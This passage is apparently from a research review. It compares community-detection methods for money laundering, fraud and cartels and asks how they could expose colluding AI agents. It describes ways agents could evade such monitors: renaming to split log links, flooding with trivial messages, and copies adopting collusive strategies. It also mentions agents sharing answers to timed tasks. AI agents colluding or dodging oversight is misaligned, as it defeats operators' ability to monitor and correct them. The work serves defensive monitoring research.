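The Rabobank study searches for cycles one community at a time because listing every circular route among 1.6 million accounts would take too long. It uses the Louvain algorithm at its default settings to find the communities. The search covers only ties whose payments all fell within one year and stayed under $10,000, the amount above which American and Canadian banks must report a transaction. According to *Network Analysis of Global Banking Systems and Detection of Suspicious Transactions*, 481,769 of the network's 3.8 million ties met both conditions. In an earlier version of the study, Bonato, Chavez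 Palan and Szava (2024) found 183 cycles, the largest with seven accounts, and flagged 646 accounts.

Nobody has confirmed that any of the 646 accounts laundered money. The data came without labels, and according to the later version of the study, investigators would still need to examine the flagged accounts. The method may also miss many criminal accounts. If 1% of accounts were criminal, as Project Hertha assumed for its simulated payments, Rabobank would have had about 16,000 criminal accounts, and the method would have flagged at most 4% of them.

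The records are also too coarse to show that money moved in a circle. For each pair of accounts, they give only the number of payments, the total amount, and the years of the first and last payments. If B paid C in March and A paid B in June of the same year, B wasn't passing on A's money, but the records don't show which payment came first.

The resolution limit is less of a problem when communities are used as areas to search for cycles. If Louvain merges several small groups, their cycles are still inside the merged community, and the method misses only cycles that cross a boundary between communities. Merging would matter much more if an analyst treated each community as a suspected ring. *Heuristic and exact modularity optimization with size-constrained communities* (2026) repeated the ring-of-cliques test with 50 cliques of five nodes. Louvain found the right groups only when the resolution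 parameter was between 5 and 40, well above the default of 1. A version that allowed only groups of two to eight nodes found all 50 at the default. Investigators who expect small rings could set such a limit, but they would need a rough idea of the rings' size first.

The card network China UnionPay scored the communities themselves. In *Intelligent Anti-Money Laundering Solution Based upon Novel Community Detection*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) started with about 10 million transfers from the first week of November 2016. They removed pairs of accounts that had dealt only with each other and split the rest into connected components. They kept only components that had 10 to 2,000 accounts and in which more than seven accounts had over 20 ties each. This left 74 components with 30,718 accounts in total.

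Li and colleagues next increased the weight of a tie if it carried more money or more transfers, if it touched a busy account, or if it carried money out of a collecting account soon after the money had come in. A version of Louvain that takes direction into account then divided the components into 536 communities. They gave each community a risk score based on its size, number of ties, amount of money, average number of ties per account and timing. They intended the score to rise when transfers were concentrated in time, but the printed formula raises it when transfers are spread out.

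The 45 communities with the highest scores lay in 13 of the 74 components. UnionPay's risk department investigated all 13 and judged nine (69%) suspicious, and the company reported some of the accounts to China's central bank. With so few cases, the method's long-run rate of finding suspicious components could be anywhere from roughly 40% to 90%. The study doesn't report whether anyone investigated the other 61 components, so we can't tell how many gangs the method missed.

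The filters also limit what kind of gang the method can find. A gang of eight accounts that deal only with one another is too small to pass. A long chain in which each account receives money from only one account and pays only one other would also fail, because none of its accounts has more than 20 ties.

It is also unclear whether the new version of Louvain found better groups than ordinary Louvain, because Li and colleagues had no list of real gangs to compare either result with. The new version's modularity was 0.572, against 0.385 for ordinary Louvain, but the two numbers aren't comparable because Li and colleagues had changed both the formula and the weights. In one component of 343 accounts, ordinary Louvain found 56 groups and the new version found 31. Li and colleagues prefer the 31 because those groups fit the timing of the transfers better.

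### Accounts that share phones, cards and devices

Payment companies often know more about an account than whom it pays. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) describes a system that a large online payment platform uses on 25 million accounts. The system separates two kinds of link between accounts. Hard links are shared phone numbers, email addresses, cards, bank accounts or national IDs, which suggest that one person controls both accounts. Soft links are shared devices, browser cookies or internet addresses, which strangers on the same public Wi-Fi could also share.

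The system first merges each group of accounts joined by hard links into one "super-node", then adds up the soft links between super-nodes. Suppose accounts A and B share a card, C and D share a phone number, B and C have used the same device, and A and D have used the same internet address. A and B become one super-node, C and D become another, and the link between them has weight 2. In 90 days of the platform's data, merging reduced 25 million accounts to 7.7 million super-nodes, of which 68% contained a single account and the largest contained 847.

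A program called LINE then gives each super-node a position in a 128-dimensional space, placing super-nodes close together if they have strong ties or similar neighbours. Finally, an algorithm called HDBSCAN finds dense clusters of super-nodes. In effect, it joins all points within a certain distance of each other, then gradually shortens that distance, so that large clusters break into smaller ones and stray points drop out. It keeps the most persistent clusters.

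This is the closest any of these systems comes to looking for stability across scales. In one respect it suits fraud better than a scan over Markov times, because it evaluates each cluster separately. It can therefore select both a small tight ring and a large loose one, even if no single distance would show both. HDBSCAN also leaves isolated accounts out of every cluster, whereas Louvain and Markov Stability assign every account to a group.

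It is unclear whether persistence improves detection. Liu reports that HDBSCAN was more robust than DBSCAN, an older algorithm that uses one fixed distance instead of persistence, but gives no figures. Liu's main claim is that the system roughly doubled coverage, the share of known fraudulent accounts that fall in a detected cluster, compared with hard links alone, while precision stayed high. Without the underlying numbers, coverage could have risen from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%. Liu also gives the minimum cluster size as two in one place and five in another, a difference that would greatly affect a search for small rings.

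The fraud the system found shows why soft links are useful. Some clusters contained accounts that had separate invented identities, and therefore no hard links, but had used the same devices. In other clusters, shared cookies tied one central account to many others. Liu associates this star-shaped pattern with the recruitment of money mules, people who let criminals move money through their accounts.

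The system can't find fraudsters whose accounts share nothing, such as someone who uses an invented identity and a new device for each one. A ring that keeps changing devices breaks into pieces too small to form a cluster, and fraudsters who use an internet café blend in with its other customers. Merging can also wrongly combine family members who share a phone number into one super-node, which no later step can separate.

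### Following payments in order

Community detection may be poorly suited to finding money laundering. Tariq and Hassani (2023), in *Topology-Agnostic Detection of Temporal Money Laundering Flows in Billion-Scale Transactions*, point out that launderers deal with each accomplice only a few times and move money through chains of several payments. They argue that the groups community detection finds in payment data usually have members only one or two payments apart, and that a bank could find those groups more simply by examining each account's immediate neighbours. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani (2026) repeat the objection in *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling*.

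Tariq and Hassani also see little point in searching for cycles, as the Rabobank method does. They say launderers spread their accounts over different banks and countries so that deposits and withdrawals don't form a cycle. Even if the money comes back, a single bank sees only the part of the route that passes through its own accounts.

Their alternative, FaSTM∀N, follows money through about 1.1 billion transactions from five large Dutch banks that had agreed to monitor payments jointly. It first removes the accounts with the most connections. These were only one in a million accounts, but removing them cut the number of transactions to 510 million.

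The method then makes each payment a node, whereas the other systems use accounts as nodes. It draws an edge from one payment to another if the account that received the first made the second within a set number of days. This rules out cycles that appear only when payment dates are ignored. It also produces many edges, since an account that receives five payments and then makes five contributes 25. The full network had 475 million payments and 25 billion edges.

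Most of those edges are coincidences. A person may receive a salary on Monday and pay the dentist on Tuesday, though the two payments are unrelated. FaSTM∀N therefore weights each edge by how regularly one payment follows the other. Suppose that B made ten payments after receiving money from A, and six of them went to C. That gives a weight of 6/10. Suppose also that eight payments into B preceded its payments to C, and six of them came from A. That gives a weight of 6/8. The method uses the larger figure, 0.75. Dropping the edges with very low weights left 2.3 billion edges.

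Tariq and Hassani use the Leiden algorithm, a community detection method, for the last grouping step, but they group payments rather than accounts. An account can appear in several groups because its payments can. Rules then flag a group as suspicious based on the size of the flow, the kinds of account at either end, and how much of the money reaches the end. Tariq and Hassani keep the exact rules secret so that criminals can't work around them, but this also prevents other researchers from repeating the test.

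FaSTM∀N achieved 70% coverage, compared with 55% for a version without the weights. Coverage here means the number of suspicious accounts one method found, as a share of all those found by any of the three methods compared, which differs from Liu's definition. The same secret rules determined which accounts counted as suspicious for all three. Coverage could be 70% even if all three missed most of the laundering in the data. Still, the result shows that weighting by regularity finds more of these accounts for nearly the same number of cases.

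The flagged groups also varied widely in length and shape. In one example, FaSTM∀N found a complete flow. FlowScope, an older method limited to a fixed number of steps per run, would have split it into two, each too small to trigger the rules.

### Can longer walks follow a laundering chain?

Markov Stability seems well suited to long chains, since Schaub and colleagues built long rings that it kept whole and modularity broke up. But those rings had strong internal ties and weak ties to the outside, so the random walker had little opportunity to leave. Accounts in a laundering chain may also pay for rent and groceries, which would give the walker more chances to leave.

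Suppose each account in a chain has one payment in and one payment out along the chain, plus ten ordinary payments, all with equal weight. At each jump, the walker has a 2/12 chance of staying on the chain. The chance that it stays on for four jumps is (1/6)⁴, or about 0.08%, and a longer walk is even more likely to leave the chain. Modularity also fails, because each account has far more ties to its own surroundings than to the chain.

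Weighting by amount can change the outcome. If 90% of the money passing through each account belongs to the chain, the walker has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of staying on it for four jumps. Longer walks could therefore help to find chains of accounts opened for laundering and used for little else. They would be much less useful for chains that run through the everyday accounts of recruited mules.

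The shape of payment networks adds to the difficulty. Schaub and colleagues found long communities mainly where geography or some other constraint keeps ties local, as in power grids. Tariq, Kaja and Hassani describe payment networks as having few degrees of separation. This may be because a few accounts are so busy. In the Dutch data, a tiny number of accounts took part in more than half of all transactions. When employers, shops and energy companies connect nearly everyone within a few steps, a walker soon reaches accounts unrelated to the chain. Removing the busiest accounts first, as FaSTM∀N does, should reduce the problem.

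Size is another obstacle because a large bank's network would need the linear approximation, which counts only direct ties instead of using random walks to follow chains of payments.

Running longer walks on a network of payments like the one in FaSTM∀N would be more promising, though nobody seems to have tried it on laundering data. Such networks can be long and sparse. Deprez and colleagues analysed a network of Bitcoin transactions in which two transactions were on average about 16 steps apart and each had only 2.3 edges. But payments lead only to later payments, so a walker that follows the direction of the edges can never return and eventually gets stuck. It would need occasional random jumps, and at the usual rate of 0.15 it would follow only about six edges between jumps.

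Tariq and colleagues already use random walks in another way, starting a walker at one account and regularly sending it back there. The accounts it visits often enough form the starting account's group. Groups can overlap, so a mule who works for two rings can appear in both, which Louvain and Leiden don't allow. The weight of a tie between two accounts is the payment's share of everything the sender paid out plus its share of everything the recipient took in. If a mule's only outgoing payment is £5,000 to an exchange that receives £1 million in total, the weight is 1 + 0.005. Using a busy intermediary to hide a payment therefore shrinks only one of the two terms. The method uses one cut-off for how often the walker must visit an account, so it finds groups of roughly one scale and doesn't check whether they persist at others.

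### How much the network adds

These studies use different data and definitions of success, so their results can't be ranked against one another. Deprez and colleagues reviewed 97 papers on laundering and ran their own comparison of network methods on two public data sets. They didn't include community detection, so the comparison shows what network information adds in general but not whether searching for groups is worthwhile.

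The first data set contains 203,769 real Bitcoin transactions, with 4,545 labelled "illicit" and 42,019 labelled "licit". The second contains 500,000 simulated bank transactions, with 0.27% labelled as laundering. One model used only the details of each transaction, such as its amount, while others also used information from the network. DeepWalk and node2vec take random walks through the network and give similar descriptions to transactions that often appear on the same walks. Graph neural networks learn to combine each transaction's details with those of its neighbours.

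Deprez and colleagues scored each model by the area under its precision–recall curve. A perfect detector scores 1, and a random one gets a score about equal to the share of guilty cases in the data.

| Information used | Real Bitcoin data | Simulated bank data |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction details only | 0.587 | 0.019 |
| With measures of the surrounding network | 0.604 | 0.018 |
| With DeepWalk | 0.562 | 0.019 |
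| With node2vec | 0.622 | 0.019 |
| Graph attention network (GAT) | 0.679 | 0.008 |
| Graph isomorphism network (GIN) | 0.551 | 0.018 |

On the Bitcoin data, the best network method beat transaction details alone by 0.09, but two other network methods did worse than those details alone. On the simulated data, adding network information made almost no difference or worsened the results. The two neural networks in the table ranked in opposite order on the two data sets, with GAT the best method on one and the worst on the other. On the Bitcoin data, Node2vec used nine-step walks and did better than DeepWalk, which used three-step walks. This is weak evidence that longer walks help, because the two methods also differed in several other settings.

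Deprez and colleagues also tested detectors that learn without labels and look for unusual transactions. These are more relevant when nobody knows what the crime looks like. Their AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.74 on the simulated data. On the Bitcoin data it was between 0.13 and 0.22, far worse than guessing, because the illicit transactions looked more ordinary than the legitimate ones. They suggest that real criminals imitate average behaviour to avoid attention and that simulations leave this out. They warn that synthetic data can therefore give overly optimistic results.

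Project Hertha and an earlier BIS Innovation Hub project, Aurora (2023), both used synthetic data to test network methods for finding financial crime. Their results show how well the methods find patterns that the designers put in the data, but not how well they would work against criminals who are trying to hide.

*Extracting Money Laundering Transactions from Quasi-Temporal Graph Representation* (Tariq and Hassani, 2026) shows a smaller gap of the same kind between synthetic and real data. Its method describes each account by its Leiden community and by a random-walk group that spans up to four payments, then trains a model on labelled transactions. The method improved the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 8% on one of the synthetic data sets but by at most 1% on the real one. The real data set recorded phishing on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, so even that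 result is weak evidence about laundering through banks.

### What investigators' labels leave out

Labelled data from real banks are rare. Tariq and colleagues used records from Libra Internet Bank, which cover 385,100 accounts and include 600 labelled anomalies. They call such labels scarce and subjective, and say the definition of an anomaly may be incomplete or wrong.

The labelled cases are also a biased sample because they include only criminals who were caught. Deprez and colleagues cite a Europol estimate that authorities in the European Union confiscate 1.1% of criminal profits. Undetected launderers usually appear in the data as honest customers, so a model trained on those data learns to treat similar behaviour as innocent.

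The bias can make a detector look much better than it is. Suppose a bank has 100 rings that collect money in one account and 100 that pass it along chains, and its investigators have caught half of the collecting rings but only 5% of the chains. A new detector finds 90% of the collecting rings and 10% of the chains, whether or not investigators already know about them. It finds 100 of the 200 rings, so its true recall is 50%. But if the bank tests it only on the 55 rings that investigators have caught, its measured recall is about 83%.

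Measured precision errs in the opposite direction, because about 54 of the 100 rings that the detector finds are not yet known to the bank and would count as false alarms. Researchers can't correct for either error without knowing how many rings of each kind remain undetected, and they can't get those numbers from the labels.

Methods that train without labels, such as Liu's, avoid learning the bias in the labels, but that bias still affects their test results. Liu's coverage figure counts only known fraudulent accounts, so a system could double it by finding more fraud of a familiar kind and still miss every other kind.

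Human review is a normal part of these systems, and it gets around part of the problem because investigators can recognise a ring that isn't in the records yet. On Liu's platform, analysts examine each cluster before anyone acts on it, and their decisions help to identify unreliable kinds of link. Reviewers need groups small enough to understand, and Tariq and Hassani warn that a very large community can be impossible for a person to analyse. Reviewers also need time to sort through false alerts, which make up 95% of banks' automatic alerts according to an estimate cited in Tariq and Hassani's 2026 paper. UnionPay's nine out of 13 isn't directly comparable with that estimate, because it counts whole networks that had already passed several filters, and the reviewers judged the nine suspicious without proving a crime.

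Reviewing flagged groups can reveal false alarms but not missed rings. To estimate how many rings a system misses, investigators would also have to examine a random sample of the groups it didn't flag, preferably without knowing which groups it had flagged. Neither Liu nor Li and colleagues report doing this, and it would take a lot of work. If one unflagged group in 1,000 were a ring, investigators would have to examine about 1,000 groups to find one.

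## Where the comparison between accounts and agents holds and where it breaks

Fraud detection relies on three features of bank accounts. Someone opened the account under a name, money that leaves it is gone, and most account holders have no reason to work together. AI agents differ on all three, although in some ways they are easier to monitor than bank customers.

| | Payment network | Network of AI agents | Effect on the search for groups |
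|---|---|---|---|
| Node | An account whose holder the bank has identified | An agent that its owner can copy, rename or restart | One agent's history may end up in several nodes |
| Edge | A transfer that has to settle | A message, which may be empty, or contact with the same object | Counting messages is a poor guide to how much a tie matters |
| What is conserved | Money | Usually nothing | Analysts can't compare what came in with what went out |
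| Who sees the network | Each bank sees its own part | An operator can log its whole platform but little beyond it | Better data within a platform, gaps between platforms |
| Labels | Past investigations, which miss many cases | Almost none outside experiments | Error rates are hard to measure |
| Honest teams | Families, businesses and their suppliers | Common, because operators deploy agents in teams | More false alarms |

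### Keeping track of an agent

Community detection needs nodes that last long enough to form ties. Criminals open accounts under invented identities, but each account takes some effort. According to Idowu and colleagues, a developer can copy, modify or restart an agent with almost no effort. If a platform bans "Model A", the developer can change 1% of its parameters and return with "Model A.1", which has a clean record. There is no accepted standard for when a modified agent counts as a new one.

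Suppose two agents exchange 20 messages in a day, and an analyst ignores pairs that exchanged fewer than five. If both agents take new names after every four messages, the log shows five pairs with four messages each, and the analyst discards them all. Copying can create false links instead. If ten copies of an agent act under one name, they look like a single busy agent, and agents that dealt with different copies seem to share a contact.

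One remedy is a permanent identifier. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose that every agent in a market should have a cryptographic identity that nobody can forge, recorded in a central directory with the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The same rule would cover agents that other agents create. They report no trial of the proposal.

With such a directory, an analyst could merge all of an owner's agents into one node, much as Liu's payment system merges accounts that share a card. Coordination between two companies would remain visible even if both restarted their agents every hour. But a coalition among one company's agents would be hidden because all its members would be the same node, so an analyst would need to search both the network of owners and the network of agents.

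Permanent names can also conflict with other defences. Idowu and colleagues suggest giving agents pseudonyms that change over time, so that they can't form the lasting partnerships that collusion needs. Changing pseudonyms would also break up the links between agents in the log, unless the operator kept a private list matching pseudonyms to agents.

### Messages are cheap and can be copied

Unlike a payment, a message costs almost nothing to send. If an agent sends 10 messages to an accomplice and 10 to other agents, a random walker leaving it has a 50% chance of going to the accomplice. Another 80 trivial messages to the others would cut that chance to 10%. In a network weighted by amount, a launderer would have to pay other people nine times as much as the accomplice to get the same effect. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a very small tax on each interaction to discourage agents from flooding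 a market with messages, but say the tax has its own risks.

Conservation also helps investigators follow a payment or a block of shares. *Coarse and fine identification of collusive clique in financial market* (Zhai, Cao and colleagues, 2016) describes a manipulation called "passing the parcel", in which traders pass shares around a loop to make a stock look popular. In its example, A sells B 300 shares and then 250, B sells C 450 and then 100, and C sells 550 back to A. Each trader passes on 550 shares in total, so after 11 minutes all three hold as many shares as they started with. The matching totals distinguish the loop from the same traders' other business. Zhai and colleagues tested their methods on data from the New York Stock Exchange and CME Group, and report finding all the main collusive scenarios in the data they selected. That result doesn't measure how often the methods raise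 false alarms.

Searches for balanced loops, or for accounts that quickly pay out what they receive, don't apply to messages between agents. An agent that passes on an instruction still has it and can send it to ten others, each of which can reword it before passing it on, so there are no incoming and outgoing totals to match. These searches do apply when agents pay one another for services, because those payments are conserved just as bank transfers are.

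### What an operator can see and repeat

An operator can record every message and action on its own platform, so it sees more than a single bank does. This advantage shrinks when agents belong to different organisations. Idowu and colleagues note that privacy rules and access limits can then prevent any one monitor from seeing everything.

An operator can also repeat events, which a bank can't do with its customers' transactions. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying an episode under changed conditions, for instance with some of the communication removed, to see whether the agents still coordinate. An operator could also produce logs of non-colluding agents for comparison whenever it needs them, although staged runs may differ from real use. Idowu and colleagues warn that in new applications, nobody may know how such agents ought to behave.

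Honest teams are common among agents, but the operator knows which agents it assigned to work together. It could therefore look for strong ties that the assignments don't explain. This could reveal a coalition that spans several teams, but not one whose members all belong to the same team.

### Copies that act alike

Some detectors link traders because they behave alike, even if they never deal with each other. In *Detecting Collusive Cliques in Futures Markets Based on Trading Behaviors*, Wang, Zhou and Guan (2011) applied this idea to about 1.9 million orders placed on the Shanghai Futures Exchange over nine trading days in 2008. They divided each day into short periods and added up each trader's orders in each period, counting purchases as positive and sales as negative. They linked any two traders whose totals were strongly correlated that day. After combining the days, they dropped links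 that appeared on too few of them and treated the remaining connected groups as suspects. The exchange piloted a tool based on the method.

The worked example covers the five minutes in which at least one of two traders placed an order. The first trader's totals are 2, −3, 4, −3 and 0, and the second's are 3, −2, 7, 0 and 2. The correlation is about 0.96, although the second trader's total is higher in every minute.

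The method assumes that ordinary investors' orders are unlikely to be correlated. That may be reasonable for people who decide separately, but it fails for copies of one AI model, which may place nearly identical orders if they have the same instructions and price data.

Suppose each agent's orders are the sum of a response that all the copies share and an independent random part. The correlation between any two copies is the share of the variance that comes from the common response. If that share is 90%, every pair has a correlation of 0.9, so with any lower threshold, 50 copies produce 1,225 links and a single suspected clique, even if they have no contact with each other. Checking several days doesn't help, because the copies act alike every day. In one experiment with AI agents, similar behaviour alone produced false coalitions.

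A better test would run copies separately on the same inputs and measure how similarly they behave. Only similarity beyond that level would suggest communication. Even this test could miss tacit collusion, because copies may arrive at the same collusive strategy independently. Idowu and colleagues say that agents based on the same model are more likely to do so, and they cite research in which more varied algorithms reduced collusion. Copies are therefore likely to produce both false alarms and real collusion.

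Colluders do not always act alike, either. Zhai and colleagues object that members of a trading clique also do ordinary business with outsiders, and that each may deal with only a few of the other members. When shares pass around a loop, one trader sells while the next buys. Their totals then have opposite signs, which lowers their correlation, so Wang and colleagues' method could easily miss them.

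### Bidding cartels

Bidding cartels fall between fraud rings and coalitions of agents. Their members are firms that plan ahead, observe one another and know that the authorities are looking for them. Investigators rarely have a record of the firms' private dealings, so they build a network by linking firms that bid for the same contracts, much as they might link agents that edit the same files. But a firm is harder to replace than an agent and usually keeps its name for years.

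Wachs and Kertész (2019), in *A network approach to cartel detection in public auction markets*, linked firms that bid for the same contracts. The weight of a link is the number of contracts both firms bid for, divided by the number that at least one of them bid for, ignoring contracts with a single bidder. Their algorithm starts from one firm and keeps adding the neighbour that most improves this score:

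fitness = *s*ᵢₙ / [ (*s*ᵢₙ + *s*ₒᵤₜ)^1.5 × *n*^1.5 ]

Here *s*ᵢₙ is the weight of the links inside the group, *s*ₒᵤₜ is the weight of its links to outsiders, and *n* is the number of members. The algorithm stops when no neighbour would improve the score.

Suppose three firms have links of weight 0.5 with one another, and each has a link of 0.1 to a fourth firm, whose links to firms outside this group total 1.0. Any two of the first three score 0.080 as a group, and all three score 0.120. Adding the fourth lowers the score to 0.048, so the algorithm stops at three.

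This approach avoids two weaknesses of modularity. The score doesn't depend on the size of the whole network, so distant activity can't cause two small groups to merge. Groups can also overlap, so an agent could be placed in both an honest team and a coalition. However, the two exponents still determine which group size the algorithm favours, and Wachs and Kertész don't check whether groups persist across scales.

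They then measured two features of each group. Exclusivity is the share of the group's link weight that stays inside it, which is 1.5/1.8, or 0.83, for the three firms. Coherence is the geometric mean of the weights inside the group divided by their ordinary average. It is 1 for the three equal links, but would be 0.71 if the weights were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. High values of both mean that the firms meet one another regularly and seldom meet anyone else. Wachs and Kertész argue that these conditions help a cartel survive, because members can build trust and outsiders can't easily undercut them.

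In the 1980s, three dairies allegedly rigged bids to supply milk to schools around Cincinnati, Ohio. Two confessed and the third settled out of court. The algorithm found the three as a group in every year from 1981 to 1990, with high coherence and exclusivity. Wachs and Kertész describe the false-positive rate in Ohio as low, but this is a small test with only one cartel.

They also applied the method to nearly 150,000 public contracts in the country of Georgia, on which about 15,000 firms bid from 2011 to 2016. They compared the real groups with groups from a network in which they had shuffled the bids within each type of product. They classed a group as suspicious if both its coherence and its exclusivity were above the 80th percentile of the shuffled groups.

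| Average for each kind of group | Suspicious | Other |
|---|---|---|
| Price as a share of the maximum the buyer would pay | 0.938 | 0.914 |
| Variation in the prices of contracts won | 0.098 | 0.117 |
| Variation among the bids for a contract | 0.047 | 0.055 |
| Share of groups in which a member protested another's win | 13.4% | 23.7% |

All four differences are in the direction collusion would produce, and all are statistically significant. But the price difference is only about half a standard deviation, so price is weak evidence about any one group. The higher prices may also be innocent, because firms that face few outside competitors can charge more without any agreement.

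The Georgian data can't provide a false-alarm rate, because the country's competition authority had confirmed no cartels in public contracts. At most 20% of the shuffled groups could pass both thresholds, and only 4% would if the two features were independent. A larger share of real groups of honest firms would pass, because those firms may meet repeatedly when they operate in the same area. The equivalent comparison for agents would shuffle activity within each type of task, but honest teams would still look unusual.

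Wachs and Kertész also simulated 5,000 markets and found much more collusion in coherent and exclusive groups. This is weaker support than it seems, because they programmed each firm to collude only if it had met the same competitors in at least two-thirds of its last ten contracts and nearly all of those competitors had cooperated last time. The only exception was a 0.1% chance of spontaneous collusion.

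The cartel study treats coherence and exclusivity as closer to necessary conditions for a cartel than to proof of one, but they may not be necessary for collusion between agents. Firms need repeated contact because each is tempted to cheat the others, but copies of one model might adopt the same harmful plan the first time they meet, or without meeting at all. The method also misses cartels that divide up a market and never bid against one another, and it would miss agents that split a harmful task and never touch the same file.

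### Known cartels as training data

Competition authorities have prosecuted enough cartels for researchers to train models on them. In *Catching Bid-rigging Cartels with Graph Attention Neural Networks*, Imhof, Viklund and Huber (2025) made each tender (a contract put out for bids) a node, and linked tenders that shared many bidders and took place close together in time. The model combines each tender's statistics, such as how widely its bids vary, with those of linked tenders, so an odd result in one tender matters less if the linked tenders show a different pattern.

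To test whether the model could find cartels in a new market, Imhof and colleagues trained it on all but one market and tested it on the one left out. Average accuracy was 91% across eight markets in Switzerland and the Japanese region of Okinawa. When they added markets from Brazil, Finland and Sweden, it fell to 84%, still 10 percentage points higher than an older method that didn't use the network.

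About 60% of the tenders in the original eight markets were labeled collusive, a far higher share than is likely in ordinary use. If the model misclassified 9% of collusive tenders and 9% of honest ones, and 5% of tenders were collusive, only about 35% of its alarms would be right. The labels are also less certain than court findings, because in three of the four Okinawa markets the Japanese authorities never officially established collusion, and the case for it rests partly on an earlier model's classifications.

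In a California market where no court had found collusion, different versions of the model flagged between 1% and 6% of the 1,245 tenders. If none of the tenders involved collusion, those percentages are the model's false-alarm rates in that market.

The model did poorly on a US milk market with three cartel members, possibly the same market that Wachs and Kertész studied. Imhof and colleagues explain that collusion there hardly changed the pattern of bids. Wachs and Kertész found their milk cartel by looking at who bid alongside whom, so a network of contacts may reveal a group even when each member's actions look normal.

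Cartels are also harder to find when honest firms bid for the same contracts. Imhof and colleagues cite earlier methods that were 84% accurate when every bidder was in the cartel but only 61–77% accurate when some weren't. Agents colluding within a larger, otherwise honest team would resemble the harder case.

### Colluding stock traders

Trading data are more direct evidence than bids because they record who dealt with whom. In *Detecting stock market colluding groups with spectral clustering*, Sarswat, Abraham and Ghosh (2015) report that early researchers looked for traders who traded more heavily with one another than with everyone else, but tested their clustering methods on small simulated data sets. Sarswat and colleagues analysed 17 months of trades from India's two main stock exchanges, which handle more than a billion trades a year.

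The weight of each tie was the average of four measures, each scaled from 0 to 1: the number of trades between two traders, the volume, the price, and the share of trading partners they had in common. Spectral clustering then divided the traders into groups using the eigenvectors of a matrix built from the ties. Modularity determined the number of groups.

The weighting could mislead in two ways. Two traders are tied if both have dealt with the same third person, so a very busy trader links many strangers, as a popular web page does in an agent log. The price measure rises with the price itself, not with its distance from the market price. Two people who trade at a suspiciously low price therefore get a weaker tie, although Sarswat and colleagues say that manipulators use both very high and very low prices.

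Regulators checked the flagged groups against information that the algorithm hadn't used, such as shared addresses, phone numbers and private transfers of shares. Sarswat and colleagues report that the flagged groups included most members of the colluding groups. The details are classified and the paper gives no error rates, so the number of innocent traders in the flagged groups is unknown.

Their public test was much easier. It used a simulated network of 335 traders with two hidden groups of 50 and 60. Two traders in the same group had a 70% chance of being linked, compared with 10% for other pairs. Finding such large, dense groups is weak evidence that a method can find three traders who deal with one another now and then.

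The regulators' check would be useful for AI agents too. An operator that found a suspicious group in its messages could look for separate evidence of a connection, such as an undisclosed common owner, shared passwords or a private file that all the members had read.

### Human defences against collusion

Governments don't rely on detection alone to fight cartels. Idowu and colleagues sort their methods into five categories and suggest a version of each for AI agents:

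| Category | For people and companies | For AI agents | Some of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Fines, prison, bans from bidding | Lower rewards, loss of tools, exclusion | It is hard to say which agent was responsible, and a banned agent can return as a copy |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | Immunity for the first cartel member to confess | Immunity for the first agent to report, rewards for reporting others | Agents may file false reports or have no internal representation of collusion to report |
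| Monitoring and auditing | Statistical checks of bids and prices, followed by investigation | Full logs, overseer agents, random and triggered audits | Similar agents can look coordinated |
| Market design | Sealed bids, easier entry for new firms | Limited communication, delayed information, varied agents | The limits also hinder honest teamwork |
| Governance | Independent oversight, staff rotation | Outside audits, gradual deployment, human power to shut agents down | There are too many interactions for people to review |

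Their paper is conceptual and doesn't test the whole set of proposals, though other studies support some of them. In one simulation they cite, pricing agents received a penalty whenever they charged more than the market average, and collusion fell almost to zero as the penalty grew. The penalty works without identifying a coalition, which helps when responsibility is hard to establish.

For monitoring, Idowu and colleagues recommend overseer agents that have no stake in the task. These agents would check for suspiciously stable prices, bids or resource use, and for hidden signals in messages. Idowu and colleagues don't propose a specific method for finding groups in a network, but a search for communities could supply early warnings. A weak warning would lead to closer observation, stronger evidence would lead to an audit and limits on communication, and only high confidence would justify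 a sanction.

The payment studies mostly examined the groups their systems had flagged. Auditing a random sample of the unflagged groups would help show how many coalitions the monitor misses. This might take less work for agents than for bank accounts because episodes can be replayed, but many audits would still be needed if collusion were rare.

Audits wouldn't solve what Idowu and colleagues call the boundary problem. The same exchange of information can be useful teamwork in one setting and harmful collusion in another, so someone has to decide what the agents may coordinate on before an auditor can judge a group.

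### Proposals to monitor networks of agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose using cartel detection on AI agents. They suggest searching an agent market's transactions for circular payments and for price-fixing by supposedly independent agents, citing work by Wachs and Kertész and by Imhof and colleagues. They don't test the idea.

They also propose searching for groups because they think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many specialised agents working together. They recommend watching for "stable, high-bandwidth sub-networks" that could form the core of such a system. This core might be entirely honest, so finding one would be a reason to test what the group can do, not evidence of collusion.

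Stability here means lasting over time, whereas Markov Stability measures stability across scales. A team that works together for one afternoon may stand out at many scales in that afternoon's log and then never work together again. Two agents that exchange one message a day for a year have a lasting tie, but they may merge into a larger group at all but the finest scales. A monitor would have to measure the two separately.

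Other designs for monitoring agents don't yet search for groups. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) describes a system of rules and institutions for economies of AI agents. The system monitors individual agents and unusual interactions between pairs, and the paper lists analysis of the whole network as something still to add. Monitoring pairs could miss a loop in which A pays B, B pays C and C pays A, if each payment is normal for the two agents involved.

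Existing methods would also need changes to do this job. Tomašev and colleagues point out that researchers developed many of them for human social networks, whereas agents can be deleted and restarted, can be copied, and can act through proxies and sub-agents. A search for lasting groups would have to follow a group through these changes, even if none of its original members were still running.

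## Logs of AI agents acting together in public

Two public records from 2026 show thousands of AI agents acting on the same posts and pages outside any experiment. One covers a month on Moltbook, the social platform for AI agents, and the other covers several weeks of edits to a small German wiki, where agents shared answers to timed tasks. The wiki agents wrote openly about what they were doing, so researchers can ask whether network statistics alone would have revealed their collusion. On Moltbook, nobody knows which groups colluded or how many of the accounts were run by AI.

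### Bursts of activity on Moltbook

Mukherjee and colleagues collected public activity on Moltbook from 28 January to 26 February 2026. Their network, MoltGraph, covers 11,874 agents, 57,465 posts and 101,500 comments, and has 162,024 timed edges. Of these edges, 158,924 record an agent's action, and 3,100 record that a post appeared in one of 31 snapshots of the site's feeds.

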